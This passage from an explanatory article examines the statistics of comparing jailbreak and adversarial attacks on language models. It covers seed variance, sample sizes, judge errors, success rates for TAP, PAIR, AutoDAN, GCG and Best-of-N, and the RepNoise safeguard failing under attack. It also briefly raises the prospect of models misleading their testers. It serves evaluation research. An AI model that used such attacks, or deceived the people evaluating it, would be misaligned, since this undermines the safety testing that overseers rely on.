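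Detecting the 3-point lead reliably takes many more runs. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is a four in five chance that a real difference will come out statistically significant at the 5% level. If each attack has its own victims:

victims per attack = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gap² = 2 × 16 × 7.85 ÷ 9 ≈ 28

Running both attacks on the same victims removes much of the noise, because a victim that happens to be easy to fool raises both attacks' success rates. If the two attacks' results have correlation ρ, 2σ² in the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, six shared victims are enough, or eight after correcting for estimating the standard deviation from so few, so the researcher trains eight models instead of 56.

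The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption that would hold if four-fifths of the variance came from differences between victims that affect both attacks equally. The correlation would be lower for attacks with a lot of randomness of their own, and at 0.5 the formula gives 14 shared victims.

Extra attack seeds can help in that case. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) faces a similar problem when it compares models that play several games against each of a set of shared opponents. It uses a formula from Miller, which carries over to attacks if victims take the place of opponents:

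smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²(attack 1)/K + σ²(attack 2)/K) ÷ V)

K is the number of seeds per victim, and ω is the standard deviation, across victims, of the gap between the two attacks. Suppose there are five victims, ω is 2.5 points, and each attack's results have a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds. With one seed per victim, the smallest detectable gap is 7.7 points. Four seeds reduce it to 4.7, but adding more cannot reduce it below about 3.1. These figures are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviations as known.

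### Which published rankings would hold

The table applies the same arithmetic to four standard deviations, with separate victim models for each attack. The last two columns show the smallest observed gap that is significant at the 5% level. For single runs, the standard deviation has to come from other experiments.

| Deviation between runs (points) | Chance of ranking a 3-point lead wrongly, one run each | Chance of ranking a 20-point lead wrongly, one run each | Gap needed, one run each (points) | Gap needed, five runs each (points) |
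|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1% | Almost none | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 30% | Under 0.1% | 11 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 42% | 8% | 28 | 15 |
| 19 | 46% | 23% | 53 | 28 |

Most 20-point gaps would remain if the experiments were repeated, and so would most findings of near-total success, since rates close to 100% usually vary little. Leads of a few points often would not. For example, BERT-Attack leads TextFooler by 1.5 points on Yelp reviews, but if the two papers used different victim models, the lead would need to be 1.9 points to hold up, even assuming the smallest deviation between runs.

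The repeated runs in *MIXAT* let us check a real comparison. They include three jailbreaks against the same CAT-defended model. TAP works much like PAIR but explores several rewritings of a request at once.

| Attack | Success rate in the first run | Average of three runs | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 42.5% | 39.2% | 13% to 65% |
| PAIR | 42.5% | 21.7% | 0% to 69% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 2.5% | No spread observed |

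In the first run, which supplied the paper's main results, TAP and PAIR tied, 40 points ahead of AutoDAN. Over three runs, TAP's lead over AutoDAN is statistically significant (p = 0.03), although it would miss the stricter threshold some researchers use when making three comparisons. PAIR's average lead over AutoDAN shrinks to 19 points and is not significant (p = 0.22). TAP's lead over PAIR is not significant either (p ≈ 0.25).

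PAIR scored higher than AutoDAN in all three runs, so that ranking is probably right. But the size of the lead is very uncertain, and a 40-point gap in a single run was not enough to establish it.

### Current guidance on runs and significance

In NLP, the main formal requirement is to disclose how many runs a result is based on. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit to the field's main conferences, asks whether a paper gives error bars or similar statistics, and whether each result is a single run, an average or a maximum. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix.

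The checklist should reduce the number of papers in which readers can't tell whether a figure is an average. But it sets no minimum number of runs, so a paper can comply by reporting that its results come from a single run.

Other guidance bases the number of runs on how large a difference matters. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much the difference between two methods varies. The researcher then chooses the smallest improvement worth detecting and calculates how many seeds are needed to detect it.

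Knopov and Shvai suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method and at least five runs in the final experiment. But when they tested the procedure on a public collection of 1,000 image classifiers that differ only in their seeds, about two-thirds of five-run pilots led to an experiment that was too small. A few seeds had produced much worse models, and most pilots missed them. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance largely fixed the problem but required more runs.

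Outside NLP, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with several baselines using five seeds and found no significant difference. A simulation then used a baseline result 1.5 times as large as the new method's. Five seeds would detect that difference only 33% of the time, ten seeds 69%, and fifteen 84%. When the researchers ran fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from every baseline.

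A non-significant result is weak evidence that two attacks are equally good. To show that they are, Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses in advance a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. With a standard deviation of 4 points and a margin of 3 points, their formula gives about 31 runs per attack, even if the two attacks are exactly equal.

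A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues propose also requiring the better method to win at least 75% of paired runs. At a standard deviation of 4 points, an attack with a 3-point lead would win about 70% of them, just below the threshold. In their simulations, comparing single runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their test, with 50 runs per method, reduced those rates to about 5% and 30%.

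### The case for changing the whole evaluation

Beyer and colleagues argue for broader changes to tests of attacks on chat models. Their 2025 paper, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026 as a *Position* paper, argues that noise and bias at every stage sometimes make a fair comparison impossible. Their main recommendations are to:

- build larger sets of harmful requests and use them whole, since researchers who test on their own subsets force others to rerun every baseline;
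- standardise and document details of the software;
- compare attacks at the same cost or the same success rate;
- report how often a defended model refuses harmless requests;
- use several judges, check a sample of their decisions by hand, and draw several answers per request under realistic settings.

The list doesn't include retraining victim models with several seeds. Most of the victims discussed are released models, which could rarely be retrained this way.

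Their experiments show why software details matter. They ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests, using six set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate was between 71% and 85% in the five set-ups with a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 47% in the one without it.

The results table doesn't include the spread between repeated runs. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by chance by about 9 points on average, and by more than 15 points one time in 20. The 14-point range could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance, but the fall to 47% almost certainly isn't. In another test, on Llama 2, mishandling one invisible space character reduced GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%.

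Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. They estimated the public test results from a chart. On jailbreaks, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 requests and Claude to 247, a significant difference (p = 0.004). On harmless requests, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude 222, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.12). When people scored the jailbreak responses instead of an automatic judge, the two models' safety rates were 92% and 90%, also not a significant difference (p = 0.38). Beyer and colleagues still consider the original claim sound because larger internal tests supported it.

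Their tests treat the two models' results as independent, although both models received the same requests. Miller recommends comparing such results request by request, which is usually more sensitive. For the harmless requests, this comparison could give a p-value from about 0.002 to 0.18, depending on how many of the same requests both models refused. The published totals don't include that number, which is a good reason to release the result for every input.

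The paper includes an opposing view. Small datasets make research faster and cheaper, and they are enough to reveal large effects. Automatic judges have flaws, but no other method is practical at scale. Researchers might learn more by studying how models work internally, especially if models begin to mislead the people testing them. Other areas of machine learning, such as image generation, have also advanced quickly despite poor measures of success.

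The last argument shows that a field can progress without precise rankings, but not that any particular ranking is reliable. The point about large effects is stronger and also applies to repeated runs.

### Can researchers afford it?

Bouthillier and colleagues estimate that 100 fully independent runs, each with its own hyperparameter search, would take 1,070 hours of computing. Searching once and then varying all the other random choices took 21 hours. In most of their case studies, this was the most precise of the methods that needed less computing.

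Researchers can also spread the same number of attacked inputs over more victims. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 4 points between victims. Attacking one victim on 1,000 inputs gives a total error of 4.2 points. Attacking eight victims on 125 different inputs each reduces the error to 1.9 points. A fair comparison between attacks should use the same pairs of victim and input for each attack.

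The eight victims still require training, but researchers can share them. MultiBERTs, one of the collections that Knopov and Shvai analysed, contains 25 versions of BERT pretrained with different seeds. With a public set of fine-tuned victims, other researchers would not have to train their own, and a whole series of papers would not risk depending on one unusual model.

When the budget allows only a few repeat runs, they are most useful where two attacks have similar success rates or where a success rate is changing quickly. Souly and colleagues took this approach when they added runs near the backdoor threshold.

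### Do large effects need repeats?

One run can be enough to show that an attack is possible, but repeated runs matter for claims about how often it works or which of two attacks is better.

Even a large effect in one run can disappear in the next. The RepNoise safeguard, for example, withstood a strong attack with one seed but not with two others. A few repeats would often, but not always, reveal such a failure. Five successful runs in a row rule out only failure rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence.

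Reporting several runs would not make up for a weak attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that automated attacks on language models are less effective than skilled people and therefore make models look safer than they are. Ten runs of such an attack would give a precise estimate of its average success but little information about what a determined attacker could do.

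### When test data or judges matter more

Small test sets may be a larger source of error than seeds. Beyer and colleagues count only 100 to 500 items in common sets of harmful requests. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, even when both models answer the same ones. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference would be about 4 points with 500 questions and about 9 points with 100, however many seeds were run.

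How much this matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A researcher who claims only that one attack beats another on a particular set of 100 requests can ignore the uncertainty from choosing those requests. The full guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), offers statistical models that divide the variation in results by source and estimate how difficult each question is. A similar model could include victims and attack seeds among the sources.

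Judges can introduce even larger errors. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers, the measured success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited judges and found that their mistakes can also change which attack looks best.

The audit covered four open models and five kinds of attack, including simply asking. Of the 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged, people rated only 1,437, about 22%, as harmful. (The paper gives the share as 78%, but its counts, and its remark that higher harm ratings were rarer, support 22%.)

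The researchers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N sends slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, so false successes accumulate.

The correction is rough. It removes false successes but does not add the real ones the judge missed, so it can only lower a success rate. It may also understate the success of an attack that continues after the first flagged answer. If 30% of flagged answers are actually harmful and the judge's errors are independent, a request with ten flagged answers has a 97% chance of including at least one real success. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

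Using more judges helps less than one might expect. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures) to 70%.

Such errors are a reason to check judges before running many repeats, but repeats are still needed. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. If the judge flagged all of those answers, the check estimates its precision to within about 10 percentage points. The check could be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 80% and another 60%, but the judge's precision is 40% on the first and 80% on the second. The corrected rates are 32% and 48%, a reversal that running more seeds would not have revealed.
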